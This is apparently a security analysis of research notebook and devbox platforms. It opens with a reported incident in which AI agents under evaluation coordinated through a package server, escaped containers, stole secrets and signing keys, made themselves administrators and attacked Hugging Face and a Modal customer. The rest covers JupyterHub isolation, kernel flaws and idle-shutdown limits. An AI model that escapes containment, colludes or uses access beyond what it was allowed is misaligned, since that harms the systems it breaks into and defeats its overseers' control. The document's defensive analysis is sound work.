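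OpenAI meant to keep the containers off the internet. They got software packages from Artifactory, a package server inside the research environment, and many research workloads shared one login for it. Agents found that they could leave each other messages there. About 1,200 agents did so, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

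The agents' deepest intrusion into OpenAI's own systems came on 19 July, and OpenAI says it played no part in the Hugging Face attack. The report's timeline, in UTC, runs as follows:

- **12:03.** A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests from cloud roles that belonged to the package server.
- **14:43.** Agents took tokens for OpenAI's software build system from a machine's disk. They also used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself.
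- **15:59.** Agents broke out of a container and gained full control of the machine beneath it.
- **16:35.** Agents created a Kubernetes pod with high privileges. They used a second pod to open a copy of a machine's disk.
- **16:50 to 17:00.** Inside the evaluation, an agent replaced a helper session and then the network endpoints of its challenge, to which other agents were connecting.
- **17:37.** Staff began to stop the evaluation, five and a half hours after the alert.

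Two separate runs contributed to this. In one, agents found and used a publicly known flaw in their machine's operating system to leave the container. In the other, a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in a part of the package server that could be read without a login. The material included the server's key for signing access tokens, so the agents could make themselves administrators.

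That signing key is an extreme case of standing privilege. Agents had stolen one on 13 July, and a key of theirs still worked on 19 July, when other agents found it. OpenAI notes that the agents "did not need to maintain a persistent implant" because they could produce a new administrator token whenever they wanted.

### Which permissions the agents used

The agents started with the shared package-server login, but on 19 July the important access belonged to the machines and services around their containers. At least one machine had build-system tokens on its disk. A set of cloud credentials could list and read hundreds of secrets. An identity in the Kubernetes cluster had enough rights to make the agents cluster administrators, and other credentials let them create public entry points to part of OpenAI's internal network.

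The agents got out of their containers through software flaws, but those flaws don't fully explain how they read the secrets, which required an identity with permission. OpenAI's timeline places the reading of the secrets 76 minutes before the agents took over the machine at 15:59, so that breakout can't have supplied the credentials. Standing rights were therefore a major contributor to the damage, though software flaws started it. Those rights belonged to research infrastructure, and the report describes no case of an agent using a named researcher's login or devbox.

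OpenAI had already tried removing one standing credential. On 5 July, after the package server failed, staff found that agents had made themselves administrators. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared login from new workloads and brought up a rebuilt server the next day. By 9 July, agents had obtained anonymous, year-long tokens from the new server. The tokens didn't make them administrators, but they show that removing one credential can achieve little when the same service will issue another.

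The report does not say which identity could read the 956 secrets, why it needed to, or whether any of the secrets gave access to checkpoint storage. It describes no agent reading model weights. After the incident, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the models involved to restricted storage and removed copies from their original research locations. It did this to contain the models, not because of a known theft, but the move implies that those checkpoints had been in ordinary research storage until then.

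Outsiders have checked only part of this account. METR's reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI chose the period they examined, which ended on 13 July. CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working as an adviser to the company. California sued OpenAI in November, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports the state's allegation that agents escaped control more than 80 times. The case may make more documents public.

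The first alert on 19 July came when a monitoring tool detected that the package server's roles were making unusual requests. Uber got no such alert when somebody used Fireworks' valid credentials to read Uber's data. An agent on the invented researcher's 30-day devbox would be closer to Uber's case, because that devbox's identity reads checkpoints in normal work, so a monitor would see nothing unusual.

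OpenAI's planned fixes focus on isolation and detection. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, which separate it from the host more strongly than containers do, behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also adding sensors to the machines and increasing its monitoring of identities. It names least privilege as a core principle in its report, but its list of changes has little detail on which research identities may read which secrets. If a future agent gets through the new barriers, how far it can go will again depend on those permissions.

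### Hugging Face and Modal

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents entered through a worker, a server process in the company's production system that handles datasets uploaded by users. A malicious dataset made the worker run code. The machines the agents entered were not research machines, and that step involved no notebook or devbox, so the intrusion is not evidence that interactive environments are dangerous.

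How far an intruder can get depends heavily on the credentials available on the machine it enters. According to OpenAI, an agent on one worker used its Kubernetes service account to read a secret for the company's cluster access tool. This led to administrator-level access, and in under 13 hours agents went from running code on a single worker to controlling parts of several clusters. Another agent broke into a different worker by the same method but used the credentials of the underlying machine. Those credentials let it look up that machine and its pod, but Kubernetes refused its requests for secrets and wider listings.

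Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agents also entered a customer's system at Modal, a cloud company that runs AI workloads. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had published an endpoint with no login that let anyone on the internet run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). This case is a closer parallel to an open notebook. Modal says the agents did not breach its own platform.

The agents first ran code in the customer's environment on 9 July and were still using it late on 12 July. It mainly gave them an internet connection and a place to work outside OpenAI's controls. They used it to send requests and download private data, and eventually connected it to Hugging Face's private network with a stolen key. The standing access was a direct cause, since the agents could return at any time for more than three days. Requiring a login would have made this much harder, and shutting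 the environment down when its owner wasn't using it would at least have interrupted them. Narrower storage permissions would not have prevented most of what they did, because they brought the important credentials with them.

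## How well are users of a shared notebook platform separated from one another?

Requiring a login would probably have kept strangers out of the Modal customer's environment, but it doesn't stop someone who already has a login. On a shared notebook platform, many researchers log in to the same service. An intruder with one researcher's password, or an AI agent working in that researcher's session, starts as an ordinary user. What either can reach next depends on how well the platform separates its users.

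JupyterHub's *Security Overview* describes the software as a simple server for modestly sized groups of "semi-trusted" users, and warns that the default configuration isn't suitable for untrusted ones. The members of a research team may be semi-trusted, but anyone who steals a member's login is an untrusted user on the same server.

### From login to notebook server

JupyterHub has four main parts. A proxy forwards requests from the browser. The hub keeps the list of users and their permissions. An authenticator checks each user's identity, often through an outside service such as GitHub, and a spawner starts their notebook server.

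Suppose a researcher's server is already running and the hub uses GitHub for logins. JupyterHub's documentation describes what happens when the researcher opens a notebook in a fresh browser:

1. The notebook server finds no login cookie and sends the browser to the hub.
2. The hub doesn't recognise the browser either, so the authenticator sends the researcher to GitHub to log in.
3. GitHub sends the browser back with a short-lived code. The hub exchanges the code for a token, looks up the username and sets a cookie.
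4. The hub sends the browser back to the notebook server with a code of its own. The server exchanges this for a second token, which it stores, encrypted, in another cookie.
5. On later requests, the server asks the hub whose token it is and admits only people with permission. It remembers the answer for five minutes.

Logging in through the hub is a clear improvement on the single token or password of an ordinary Jupyter server, but the login lasts a long time. The hub and notebook server cookies both expire after 14 days by default. Their periods run separately, so a researcher who logs in to the hub and first opens the notebook server 13 days later could use the server until day 27.

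Disabling someone's GitHub account doesn't necessarily end their access sooner. The hub detects this only if its authenticator checks the account again, and few authenticators do. Without such a check, the administrator can force everyone to log in again by changing the secret that encrypts the hub's cookies. AMD Research's *Authentication Guide* describes a custom authenticator that fetches a user's GitHub teams again each time the user's server starts, but this wouldn't affect a server that has already been running for weeks.

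Deleting a user from the hub may not end their access to the machine. The Littlest JupyterHub's *Security Considerations*, written for a version of JupyterHub that runs on one machine, warns that the user's Unix account stays in place. They might still be able to log in another way, for example with an old SSH key.

### Who may open whose server

JupyterHub grants permissions called scopes. One of them, "access:servers", lets its holder open notebook servers, and an administrator can limit it to particular users or groups. Ordinary users can open only their own servers.

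The standard administrator role includes access to every user's server. An administrator who opens a researcher's server gets a shell with that researcher's files and cloud permissions. This access is useful for support, but it also lets an intruder with one administrator's login reach whatever any user of the hub can reach.

An organisation can give its support staff a narrower role, but JupyterHub has not always enforced such roles correctly. The scope "admin:users" lets its holder manage accounts without touching servers or tokens. GCVE's *GHSA-9X4Q-3GXW-849F* (2024) reports that anyone with this scope could make themselves a full administrator. Version 5.1.0 fixed this. According to JupyterHub's *Changelog*, version 5.5.1, released on 10 August 2026, fixed a less serious flaw in the limits on administrators who manage only certain groups or their members.

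Users can also share their servers if an administrator enables this. *JupyterHub CS3*, a presentation on version 5.0, explains that the owner can grant access to a person or group, or send an invite code, and that custom scopes can make the access read-only. Without a read-only limit, a colleague who accepts the invitation can run code with the owner's rights, including any right to read the checkpoint bucket.

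JupyterHub 5.5.1 also fixed a high-severity flaw in user-initiated sharing, which is off by default. According to the release announcement, hubs without this feature enabled were not affected.

### One web domain or many

JupyterHub normally puts every user's server on the same domain, at addresses such as jupyter.example.org/user/alice and jupyter.example.org/user/bob. Browsers' same-origin policy stops a page on one website from reading or controlling pages on another, but it doesn't separate Alice's server from Bob's because browsers treat them as one website.

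If Alice opens a page that Bob wrote and hosts on his server, the page can send requests to Alice's server, and her browser attaches her login cookies. If the attack succeeds, Bob can run commands on her server with her permissions, without learning her password. JupyterHub adds a separate anti-forgery token for each server, but according to its documentation, this doesn't cover every request, and a malicious page may be able to obtain another user's token.

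On a single domain, JupyterHub therefore tries to prevent users from showing each other any pages. Only a server's owner can open its pages, unless the owner has permission to share it. The administrator must also keep users from changing the software that enforces this, so users can't be allowed to install packages in the notebook server's own environment, edit its settings or freely choose its container image. Machine learning researchers routinely do these things. They can safely install packages in a separate environment for the notebook's kernel, but a researcher who can start a server from any image can turn off all of these protections.

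Giving each user a subdomain, such as alice.jupyter.example.org, lets the browser enforce the separation. Without subdomains, JupyterHub "makes no guarantees about protecting users from each other," according to its documentation. Subdomains require a DNS entry and a certificate that cover every possible username, and some institutions don't allow these. JupyterHub's *Security* guide for Kubernetes adds that the standard installation can't create such a certificate automatically.

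Separate domains don't protect Alice if she opens a malicious file on her own server. The notebook-conversion flaw fixed in Jupyter Server 2.20 let a notebook's contents run as a trusted page with access to the user's cookies and kernels (CERT.hr, 2026). Bob could leave a malicious notebook in the team's shared directory and wait for Alice to convert it. The page would come from Alice's domain, so the same-origin policy would not block it.

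### The two flaws from spring 2026

Two JupyterHub flaws account for most of the 2026 matches in Bitsight's internet scans, and both involve tricking a logged-in user's browser.

The first, CVE-2026-33709, is an open redirect. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-33709* (2026) explains that an attacker could write a link that opened the genuine JupyterHub login page and, after login, sent the user to a website of the attacker's choice. That site could imitate the login page, claim the password was wrong and ask for it again. The flaw doesn't open a notebook or reveal a password by itself, and its severity score is 6.1 out of 10. JupyterHub 5.4.4 fixed it in March.

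The second, CVE-2026-40864, is a cross-site request forgery flaw. JupyterHub treated requests that browsers label "no-cors" as coming from its own pages, but other websites can send such requests too. According to GCVE's *GHSA-M68R-V472-JGQ9* (2026), a malicious website could therefore submit some of the hub's forms through a user's browser. It could start the user's notebook server but not access it. The US government's entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-40864 Detail*, lists versions 4.1.0 to 5.4.4 as affected.

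An attacker with an account and permission to share could also make another user accept access to the attacker's server. On a single-domain hub, the attacker needs the victim to open a page on that server, and accepting the share removes the check that would otherwise block this. The advisory doesn't describe this use of sharing, which also depends on getting the victim to visit the page.

JupyterHub had changed the faulty check in version 4.1.0, the release that fixed an earlier cross-user attack. Launchpad's *CVE 2024-28233* describes that attack, in which a malicious page could gain full access to a user's server on a single-domain hub. Hubs with per-user domains were vulnerable only if users also controlled other applications on neighbouring domains. The 2024 flaw was much more dangerous than either of the flaws from spring 2026.

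The scan figures for the two newer flaws shouldn't be added together, because a hub running any version from 4.1.0 to 5.4.3 has both flaws. Bitsight's *CVE-2026-40864 Details* lists about 2,700 observations by industry, and Bitsight's *CVE-2026-33709 Details* lists about 2,600.

JupyterHub (2026) also announced a fix, released alongside version 5.4.4, to how the authenticator for Auth0, a commercial login service, verifies email addresses. This fix may have mattered more to some hubs, because if a hub identifies people by email and accepts an unverified address, somebody might be able to log in as a colleague. Separate domains and pods would not protect the colleague, because the hub would give the intruder the colleague's own server.

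### What a pod per user adds

On Kubernetes, KubeSpawner starts a separate pod for each user. One user's processes normally can't see another's, and each pod contains only the files the platform mounts in it. The project's Kubernetes distribution adds several restrictions by default.

The notebook runs as an ordinary user. *Secureish hub* (yuvipanda, 2019), a sample configuration from a JupyterHub developer, describes user ID 1000 as the existing default; root is ID 0. According to JupyterHub's *Changes in KubeSpawner*, KubeSpawner has also blocked privilege escalation since November 2021, so users can't run administrator commands with sudo. Kubernetes does this with the Linux setting no_new_privs, which stops a program from gaining more rights than the process that started it.

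According to JupyterHub's Kubernetes guide, the notebook gets no Kubernetes token either, so an intruder cannot use the pod's service account to read secrets or start other pods. Researchers also cannot submit training jobs to Kubernetes from their notebooks. An administrator can restore that ability by naming a service account for users' pods, which the guide compares to writing sudo rules, but the setting it shows gives every user the same account.

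By default, the distribution blocks access to the cloud metadata service with both a network policy and a privileged container that adds a firewall rule to the pod before the notebook starts. A cluster that forbids privileged containers has to rely on the network policy alone.

Network policies also stop a notebook from connecting to most private addresses, including internal databases and dashboards, and let only specially labelled pods connect to the notebook's port. Before version 2.0.0 of the distribution, notebooks could connect to anything. Blocking private addresses by default suits a class of students, who have no reason to explore a university's internal network, but an administrator at an AI developer may have to relax the restriction for researchers who debug training runs across several machines.

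If the cluster silently ignores these policies, the firewall rule still protects the metadata address, but any pod can connect to another user's notebook, though it would still have to get past the login. But by default, JupyterHub doesn't encrypt traffic between the proxy, the hub and the notebooks, which gives an eavesdropper on the internal network the same opportunity as Satellite does.

Operators can add stricter limits. *Configure spawned notebook policy in PSS enforced kubernetes environment*, a thread on Jupyter's forum, suggests removing all the container's special system rights, preventing it from running as root and filtering its system calls. These limits make it harder to attack the machine from inside a pod, but all pods on the machine still share its kernel.

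### The CopyFail test

In April 2026, researchers disclosed CopyFail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw in the Linux kernel. Hypernode, a web hosting company, says it affects roughly all major kernels since 2017. A program on the machine can use the kernel's encryption functions to corrupt the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory, and then become root. In a Kubernetes cluster, an attacker might use the flaw to break out of a container. An intruder who controls the machine can read the files and tokens of every pod on it.

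Hypernode considered the risk to its customers minimal because nobody can exploit CopyFail (CVE-2026-31431) remotely. That does little to protect a notebook platform, where users run their own programs on the platform's machines. The AI software company H2O told its customers to disable notebooks until they had patched the kernel (*H2O's response to CVE-2026-31431*).

In *Protecting our hubs against the CopyFail kernel exploit*, 2i2c, a non-profit that runs JupyterHubs for research and education, reports that its staff ran a published attack designed for Kubernetes on a staging hub and found that it couldn't break out of the container. 2i2c names the platforms as "AWS and EKS", but EKS is Amazon's Kubernetes service, so it isn't clear whether the staff tried the attack on any other cloud.

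2i2c partly credits the published attack's failure to the 2021 change that blocked privilege escalation. This is plausible if the attack needed to run an altered program as root inside the container, because no_new_privs would have stopped the program from gaining root rights. But 2i2c doesn't report which step failed, and the attack may also have relied on some condition that 2i2c's hub didn't meet. Christophe points out in *Stop worrying about 'allowPrivilegeEscalation'* that this setting does not prevent processes from escaping a container. It doesn't stop a program from corrupting the page cache either, so another attack might use the corrupted files in a way the setting doesn't block.

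The post describes the hubs as both "likely not at risk" and "not vulnerable". One failed attack supports only the first description, and 2i2c sensibly added more protection. On every machine, it installed a program that blocks the kernel features CopyFail needs. It also moved its Google clusters to a patched system image, but Amazon did not yet have one for its current version of Linux. 2i2c considered blocking the vulnerable kernel module from loading too, but this probably wouldn't have worked on Amazon, which builds that module into the kernel.

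Soon afterwards, somebody leaked details of another set of kernel flaws, Dirty Frag, before developers could prepare a patch. 2i2c's *Protecting our hubs against the Dirty Frag kernel exploit* reports the same test with the same result, and the same kind of blocking program as extra protection. This second failed attack strengthens the evidence, but less than an unrelated attack would have, because Dirty Frag belongs to the same class of flaw as CopyFail.

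Other platforms were vulnerable. Red Hat's *How to mitigate the Copy Fail CVE-2026-31431 in OpenShift 4* confirms that the flaw affected OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30* (2026) reports that the university found its research cluster vulnerable on the morning of 30 April and rebooted it at once, which killed all running jobs. An AI developer would be reluctant to reboot during a large training run. An operator can load a blocking program like 2i2c's into a running kernel to reduce the risk immediately, then reboot later.

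Container escapes are a practical concern for AI developers. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a container through a publicly known operating system flaw. Running each user's notebook in its own virtual machine would give it a separate kernel, but this takes more resources and can make fast GPU access harder to provide.

### GPUs and group directories

Containers on a GPU machine normally share its GPU driver, which runs with the kernel's privileges, so a flaw in the driver could give a user another way out of their container. Some hubs also share the GPUs themselves. Boettiger Lab's *JupyterHub* guide describes a university lab's hub with time-slicing, in which several users take turns on one GPU. Time-slicing doesn't reserve memory for each user or contain faults, so one person's program can crash another's. Giving each session whole GPUs avoids that problem but leaves the driver shared.

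Teams also share files on purpose. A group directory may hold datasets, code and checkpoints, and the platform mounts it in every member's pod. If all those pods run as user ID 1000, the file system treats all members as one user and can't protect Alice's files there from Bob. Slurm handles this better because each researcher has their own Unix user ID.

Home directories are safer when each pod mounts only its owner's. If a pod also mounts the parent directory, the user's shell may be able to open everyone's files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5422* describes a flaw in Jupyter Server that could let a user with few rights read and change files in neighbouring directories, which Red Hat considers a particular risk in shared hosting. The flaw would expose little in a pod that contains no other user's files.

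### One cloud identity for everyone

Users in separate pods still share storage rights if every pod has the same cloud identity. Suppose twelve researchers use one hub, and an administrator links their pods' service account to a role that can read the bucket "team-checkpoints". Each researcher has a separate login, home directory and pod, but an intruder who gets into any one of the pods can download every checkpoint in the bucket.

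Blocking the metadata service doesn't always keep a notebook from getting cloud credentials. The default block stops notebooks from using the machine's own role, which may have broad rights over the cluster. On Amazon's EKS, however, a pod can get credentials for its own role through a mounted token, which the block doesn't cover, so a notebook can still use any role the administrator has given it.

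On Google's cloud, pods get their credentials through the metadata address, so blocking that address can stop legitimate work. In *Cannot acess metadata server from singleUser pods*, another thread on Jupyter's forum, an operator who wanted users' notebooks to list a storage bucket turned off the firewall rule and the notebook's entire network policy. Turning off the policy would also have removed the restrictions on internal addresses. One thread doesn't show how often this happens, but any hub whose users need cloud storage has to give them credentials somehow.

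An administrator can give different teams different identities. JupyterHub 5.1 added a setting that lets the spawner start servers differently depending on the user's groups. A hub could use it to start each team's pods under a separate service account, linked to a role that can read only that team's buckets. With an authenticator like AMD Research's, the groups could come from GitHub teams, so a researcher who changed teams would get the new role the next time their server started.

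Giving each user a separate identity would separate them further. The hub can run custom code before it starts a user's server, and that code could select or create a service account for the user. Some authenticators instead pass the user's access token to the notebook server, and a cloud service that accepts the token could apply that user's permissions. The storage records would then show whose session read a checkpoint, and an administrator could withdraw one researcher's access without affecting the others.

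On EKS, a hub with 300 users would then need 300 links between service accounts and roles instead of one. Team identities need far fewer links, but an intruder in one session can still read everything the team stores.

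## How much exposure do idle culling and maximum lifetimes remove?

An intruder can use a notebook server only while it is running, so many platforms shut servers down when nobody seems to need them. Idle culling stops a server after a set time without activity. A maximum lifetime stops it after a set time even if somebody is using it. Logging out usually doesn't stop the server. On Fornax, a cloud platform for astronomers, a server keeps running after its user logs out, and NASA notes that the user can reconnect from a different machine.

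### How a hub tells whether a server is idle

On JupyterHub, a small program called jupyterhub-idle-culler gets a list of users' servers from the hub, with the time of each one's last activity, and has the hub stop any server that has been idle too long. According to JupyterHub, the culler needed full administrator rights before version 2.0 of the hub. It now needs permission only to list users, read their activity and stop their servers, which makes its token much less useful to a thief.

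The hub gets activity times from some proxies, which report when they last carried traffic to a server, and from each notebook server, which reports on browser requests, kernels and terminals. The server's reports can be five minutes apart, and it checks its browser connections every 30 seconds, so JupyterHub advises an idle limit longer than the two intervals combined. A ten-minute limit is therefore not far above the shortest one that works reliably.

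The proxy helps explain why an open browser tab keeps some servers running but not others. The proxy in JupyterHub's standard Kubernetes distribution reports traffic, and an open notebook page exchanges small messages with its server even when nobody is typing. The Alan Turing Institute's *Optimising the JupyterHub* warns that a computer left on with the page open doesn't count as inactive. The Littlest JupyterHub's proxy doesn't report traffic, so the hub relies on the notebook server's own reports, which can be erratic. In GEOMAR's *Idle/Orphaned Jupyter processes that block memory resources*, a research cluster user found that a server with an untouched tab sometimes shut itself down and sometimes didn't, so the user added a fixed time limit.

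Kernel culling is a separate timer inside the notebook server. It stops idle kernels and deletes their variables but leaves the server, its terminal and its credentials available, so on its own it does little to keep an intruder out. It can help indirectly, because an idle kernel with an open page can make the whole server look active, and stopping that kernel lets the server's idle time begin.

The idle timers for kernels and servers can run one after the other. Nebari, an open-source data science platform, stops idle kernels and terminals after 15 minutes and the server 15 minutes later, or about 30 minutes in all, according to its *Update JupyterHub idle-culling settings*. The examples in 2i2c's *Cull resources* set the idle timeout to 30 minutes for servers and an hour for kernels. On a hub with both settings, a notebook left open in a browser might last about 90 minutes, three times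 the server timeout.

Long calculations cause the most trouble for idle culling. In 2023, 2i2c explained that its hubs could fail to detect a silent terminal command or a kernel that calculates for hours without printing anything. A loop that prints a line every minute counts as activity. A hub may therefore shut down a useful training run after an hour while a pointless loop runs for weeks.

Other products define activity differently:

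- On Vertex AI Workbench, running a cell or printing new output resets the timer, but processor use doesn't, according to Google Cloud's *Idle shutdown*.
- SageMaker Studio treats JupyterLab as idle when it has no active kernel or terminal sessions (AWS's *Idle shutdown*).
- Azure Machine Learning also requires that there are no SSH or VS Code connections, according to a reply to Teoh (2023), in *Why Azure Compute did not shut down automatically*. It ends VS Code connections after three hours without activity.
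- Coder, a devbox product, counts any open editor, terminal or SSH session as activity (Coder's *Managing workspace schedules*).
- Fornax spares sessions whose jobs are using the processor, according to NASA. Code Ocean's *Download Settings* sets the threshold for that research platform at 5% of the session's processor allowance.

Judging idleness by processor use is easier on researchers, but a server infected with a cryptocurrency miner would never look idle on Fornax or Code Ocean, because the miner keeps the processor busy. Workbench would stop the same server if the miner ran outside the notebook and the researcher had gone home.

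### One researcher's week

Suppose a researcher uses a notebook server from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 13:00 to 16:00 every weekday, for a total of 30 hours a week. If nothing stops the server, it is live for all 168 hours of the week and unused for 138 of them.

Those 138 hours consist of five lunch breaks of one hour, four nights of 17 hours and a weekend of 65 hours. During each gap, the server stays up until the idle limit passes or the researcher comes back, whichever happens first. With an idle limit of *t* hours, the weekly total is therefore:

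30 + 5 × min(1, *t*) + 4 × min(17, *t*) + min(65, *t*)

With a 24-hour idle limit, the server runs through every lunch break and weeknight and stops at 16:00 on Saturday, for a total of 30 + 5 + 68 + 24 = 127 hours. A one-hour limit stops it at 17:00 each day, which gives 30 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 40 hours. A ten-minute limit stops it at 12:10 and 16:10 each day, so the ten gaps add only 100 minutes to the 30 hours, for a total of about 32 hours.

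The 24-hour limit removes 30% of the unused hours, whereas the one-hour limit removes 93%. Shortening the limit from one hour to ten minutes removes about eight more hours a week, but the researcher loses what is in the server's memory every lunchtime as well as every night. For this schedule, one hour looks like the better choice.

The true totals are slightly higher because the culler checks servers at intervals. With a check every ten minutes, each shutdown can come up to ten minutes late.

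### What the defaults achieve

The Littlest JupyterHub's *Culling idle notebook servers* now gives a default idle limit of one hour, with a check every 10 minutes. An older version of the guide gave a limit of 10 minutes and a check every minute, so hubs set up from the two versions may leave idle servers running for quite different lengths of time.

Some platforms allow much longer gaps. FinnGen's *Timeouts and saving your work (backups, github)* gives a 24-hour limit for a Finnish genetics project's virtual machines. Renku's *Changes to culling of idle sessions* announced that a shared research platform would cut its limit from 12 hours to two because unattended sessions were taking up resources. In the example week, that cut would reduce the server's live time from 95 hours to 45.

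SageMaker Studio culls idle servers only if an administrator turns the feature on. The default limit is 10,080 minutes, or seven days, according to AWS's *Set up idle shutdown*. The researcher is never away that long, so the default would never stop the server. The new setting also doesn't affect notebooks that are already running until somebody restarts them, so it misses the forgotten sessions that may have prompted the change.

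The table applies the same formula to several products, ignoring delays between checks. A dash means the product's idle-shutdown guide gives no maximum lifetime.

| Platform | Idle limit | Maximum lifetime | Hours live in the example week |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA Fornax | 15 minutes | 48 hours | 33 |
| Google Cloud Workstations | 20 minutes | 12 hours | 33 |
| Nebari | About 30 minutes | – | 35 |
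| 2i2c (example settings) | 30 minutes | 12 hours | 35 |
| The Littlest JupyterHub | 1 hour | None | 40 |
| Google Cloud Vertex AI Workbench | 3 hours | – | 50 |
| FinnGen | 24 hours | – | 127 |
| AWS SageMaker Studio (turned on, no value entered) | 7 days | – | 168 |

A Slurm time limit can get a similar result without measuring activity. Under the University of Chicago's four-hour limit, a notebook started at 9:00 ends by 13:00, and one started at 13:00 ends by 17:00. The week's total is 40 hours, the same as with a one-hour idle limit, and an open tab or a printing loop can't extend it. Longer limits remove less exposure, and a notebook that ran for the seven days Meta allows its jobs would stay up all week.

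### Adding a maximum lifetime

Now suppose the researcher leaves a loop running that prints a line every minute. None of the idle limits in the table that depend on kernel activity will stop the server, so it is live for all 168 hours of the week. If the researcher starts it at 9:00 each weekday, a 12-hour maximum lifetime stops it at 21:00, for a total of 5 × 12 = 60 hours. That is still twice the time in use, but the maximum lifetime doesn't depend on how activity is defined.

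Neither jupyterhub-idle-culler nor The Littlest JupyterHub sets a maximum lifetime unless an administrator adds one. Cloud Workstations, Google's devbox service, has a 12-hour maximum by default. Google Cloud recommends shutting workstations down daily to save money and so that they pick up security updates when they restart. Stopping and restarting Microsoft's notebook machines every night may not update their software, though. Microsoft releases new system images for them every month but doesn't update a machine automatically after deployment, according to its *Manage an Azure Machine Learning compute instance*.

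Coder's paid version can force workspaces to stop daily, or at intervals of up to 16 weeks. Coder's *Workspace Scheduling* explains that this prevents an open connection from keeping a workspace running forever. The stop comes at the start of the user's "quiet hours", by default midnight UTC, which is late afternoon in California. If a workspace starts less than two hours before then, Coder waits until the next scheduled stop. A workspace with a daily stop can therefore run for nearly 26 hours.

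Automatic starts can undo some of the benefit. Coder describes a schedule that starts a workspace at 9:00 each weekday and stops it nine hours later. If the owner is on holiday, the workspace still runs for 45 hours a week, unless it has gone unused long enough for Coder to mark it dormant and require a manual start.

### What a shutdown does to an intruder

Cutting the server's live time from 168 hours a week to 40 lowers a stranger's chance of finding it running at a random moment from 100% to about 24%. No idle limit can lower that chance below about 18%, because the researcher uses the server for 30 hours a week. The benefit is smaller if the stranger tries again later or works the same hours as the researcher.

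A thief who has the researcher's login can use it to start the server if it isn't running. According to Google Cloud's *Agent-optimized development*, opening a suspended workstation's web address or connecting by SSH wakes it automatically. Since April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Workstations release notes*, administrators have also been able to set stopped workstations to restart when a user visits them.

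An intruder's commands count as activity, so an idle timer would probably not have ended the nine-hour session in the Marimo case that Sysdig reported in September, unless the intruder paused for longer than the limit. A maximum lifetime would have ended it eventually, but some of the thefts from Sysdig's decoys took only minutes.

A full shutdown clears the server's memory, including the notebook's variables, any passwords in its environment variables, and any malware that runs only in memory. But passwords and keys already copied from the server still work elsewhere.

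Some products suspend a machine instead of stopping it. Google Cloud's suspension saves the machine's memory, running processes and open files to disk and restores them when the user reconnects. This suits researchers and stops most charges, but it would also restore any malware in memory.

Files in the home directory survive even a full shutdown. On Fornax, a script in the home directory runs whenever the user opens a terminal, and extensions for its browser-based code editor also persist there. Koske used this kind of start-up file, so a nightly shutdown would interrupt it only until the researcher next opened a terminal.

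Deleting the whole home directory would solve this, but researchers need their code and results. Google Cloud lets administrators mark directories as ephemeral so that they don't persist between sessions. A platform could also replace the start-up files with clean copies whenever a server starts. Many researchers customise those files, and they would then have to request any changes.

Idle culling is a poor substitute for limiting access to checkpoints. With a one-hour idle limit and the same weekly schedule, the devbox from the first example would be live for about 170 hours in 30 days, although its researcher needed the checkpoints for only eight hours.

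### Programs that keep a server awake

Users can easily defeat an idle timer with an add-on. *jupyter-keepalive* is meant to "keep jupyter servers alive while you walk away". *jupyter_cpu_alive* checks processor use every five minutes by default and, if it is above 70%, updates the server's record of its last activity. *Jupyter Background Keep-Alive* contacts Jupyter from a background process, though its developers no longer maintain it.

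Kernel culling can be even easier to turn off. On 2i2c's hubs, a user could do it with a settings file in their home directory. A contributor to *How to set culling for single user pods* points out that users can't configure the hub's own culler. But that culler relies on reports from a notebook server that the user controls, and *jupyter_cpu_alive* exploits this to get around it. A maximum lifetime is harder to evade because the hub can measure a server's age without relying on the server's reports.

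Keep-alive programs have become an official feature because of AI agents. An agent may work for hours while its user is away, and an idle timer based on typing would shut it down. In April 2026, Google Cloud added a script to its workstation images that prevents idle shutdown while it runs. Google Cloud's sample settings for coding agents such as Claude Code start the script when the user sends a request and stop it when the agent finishes or needs an answer. Coder extends a workspace's deadline when an agent reports that it is working.

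This is reasonable for legitimate work, but it lets the agent decide how long its environment stays up. If the agent crashes before it stops the script, the workstation may continue to look busy. An intruder can run the same script. The 12-hour maximum is then the only automatic limit, and if an administrator removes it to allow long agent tasks, nothing will automatically stop a forgotten workstation.

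### Cost as the main reason

Most providers justify automatic shutdown by cost, including AWS, Google Cloud (in its Workbench guide), Coder and FinnGen. The Littlest JupyterHub, Renku and Jupyter Enterprise Gateway's *Culling idle kernels* cite the use of shared resources. *Culling idle kernels* recommends a 12-hour limit for kernels, but culling is off by default.

Security is a less common reason for these limits, and it often applies to logins rather than servers. Seven Bridges' *Data Studio Session Activity and Automatic Logout* cites security for a 60-minute limit on inactive users, and Anaconda's *Configuring session timeouts* cites it for limits on login sessions. An automatic logout helps if somebody walks up to an unlocked laptop, but it may leave the notebook server running.

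An organisation's reason for stopping idle servers affects which ones it stops. A team that wants to save money may exempt a notebook without a GPU because it costs little to leave on, but that notebook may be able to read the same checkpoint bucket as a server with eight GPUs. For security, the administrator should set the limit according to what the server can reach. However, idle GPUs are expensive enough that managers may support a shutdown policy even if they don't care about intruders. None of these providers estimates how many attacks its shutdowns prevent.

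### Lost work and temporary exemptions

Researchers object that a shutdown can destroy hours of work. FinnGen warns that unsaved changes disappear when its machines stop. In *JupyterLab Idle Timeout for Long-Running Data Extraction*, Christina describes a script for extracting astronomical spectra that didn't finish before Fornax shut the server down. Devbox users have the same problem. Red Hat's *Workspace idling in VS Code should not happen* asks the company's developers to keep workspaces running during long builds and machine learning tasks, even when the user isn't touching the editor. In *Enabling auto-shutdown of idle computes in Machine Learning causes shutdowns*, an Azure customer reports losing active jobs.

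When an idle limit is too strict, administrators sometimes switch culling off for everyone, which leaves the hub with no limit. In *Allow users to run a notebook for 12+ hours*, an administrator did this as a temporary fix after the culler kept killing notebooks with long-running cells. In *Keep Juypterhub running in Background*, an operator whose scheduled jobs had failed to run overnight was advised to do the same. Both examples are complaints on support forums, so they can't show how often culling interrupts real work.

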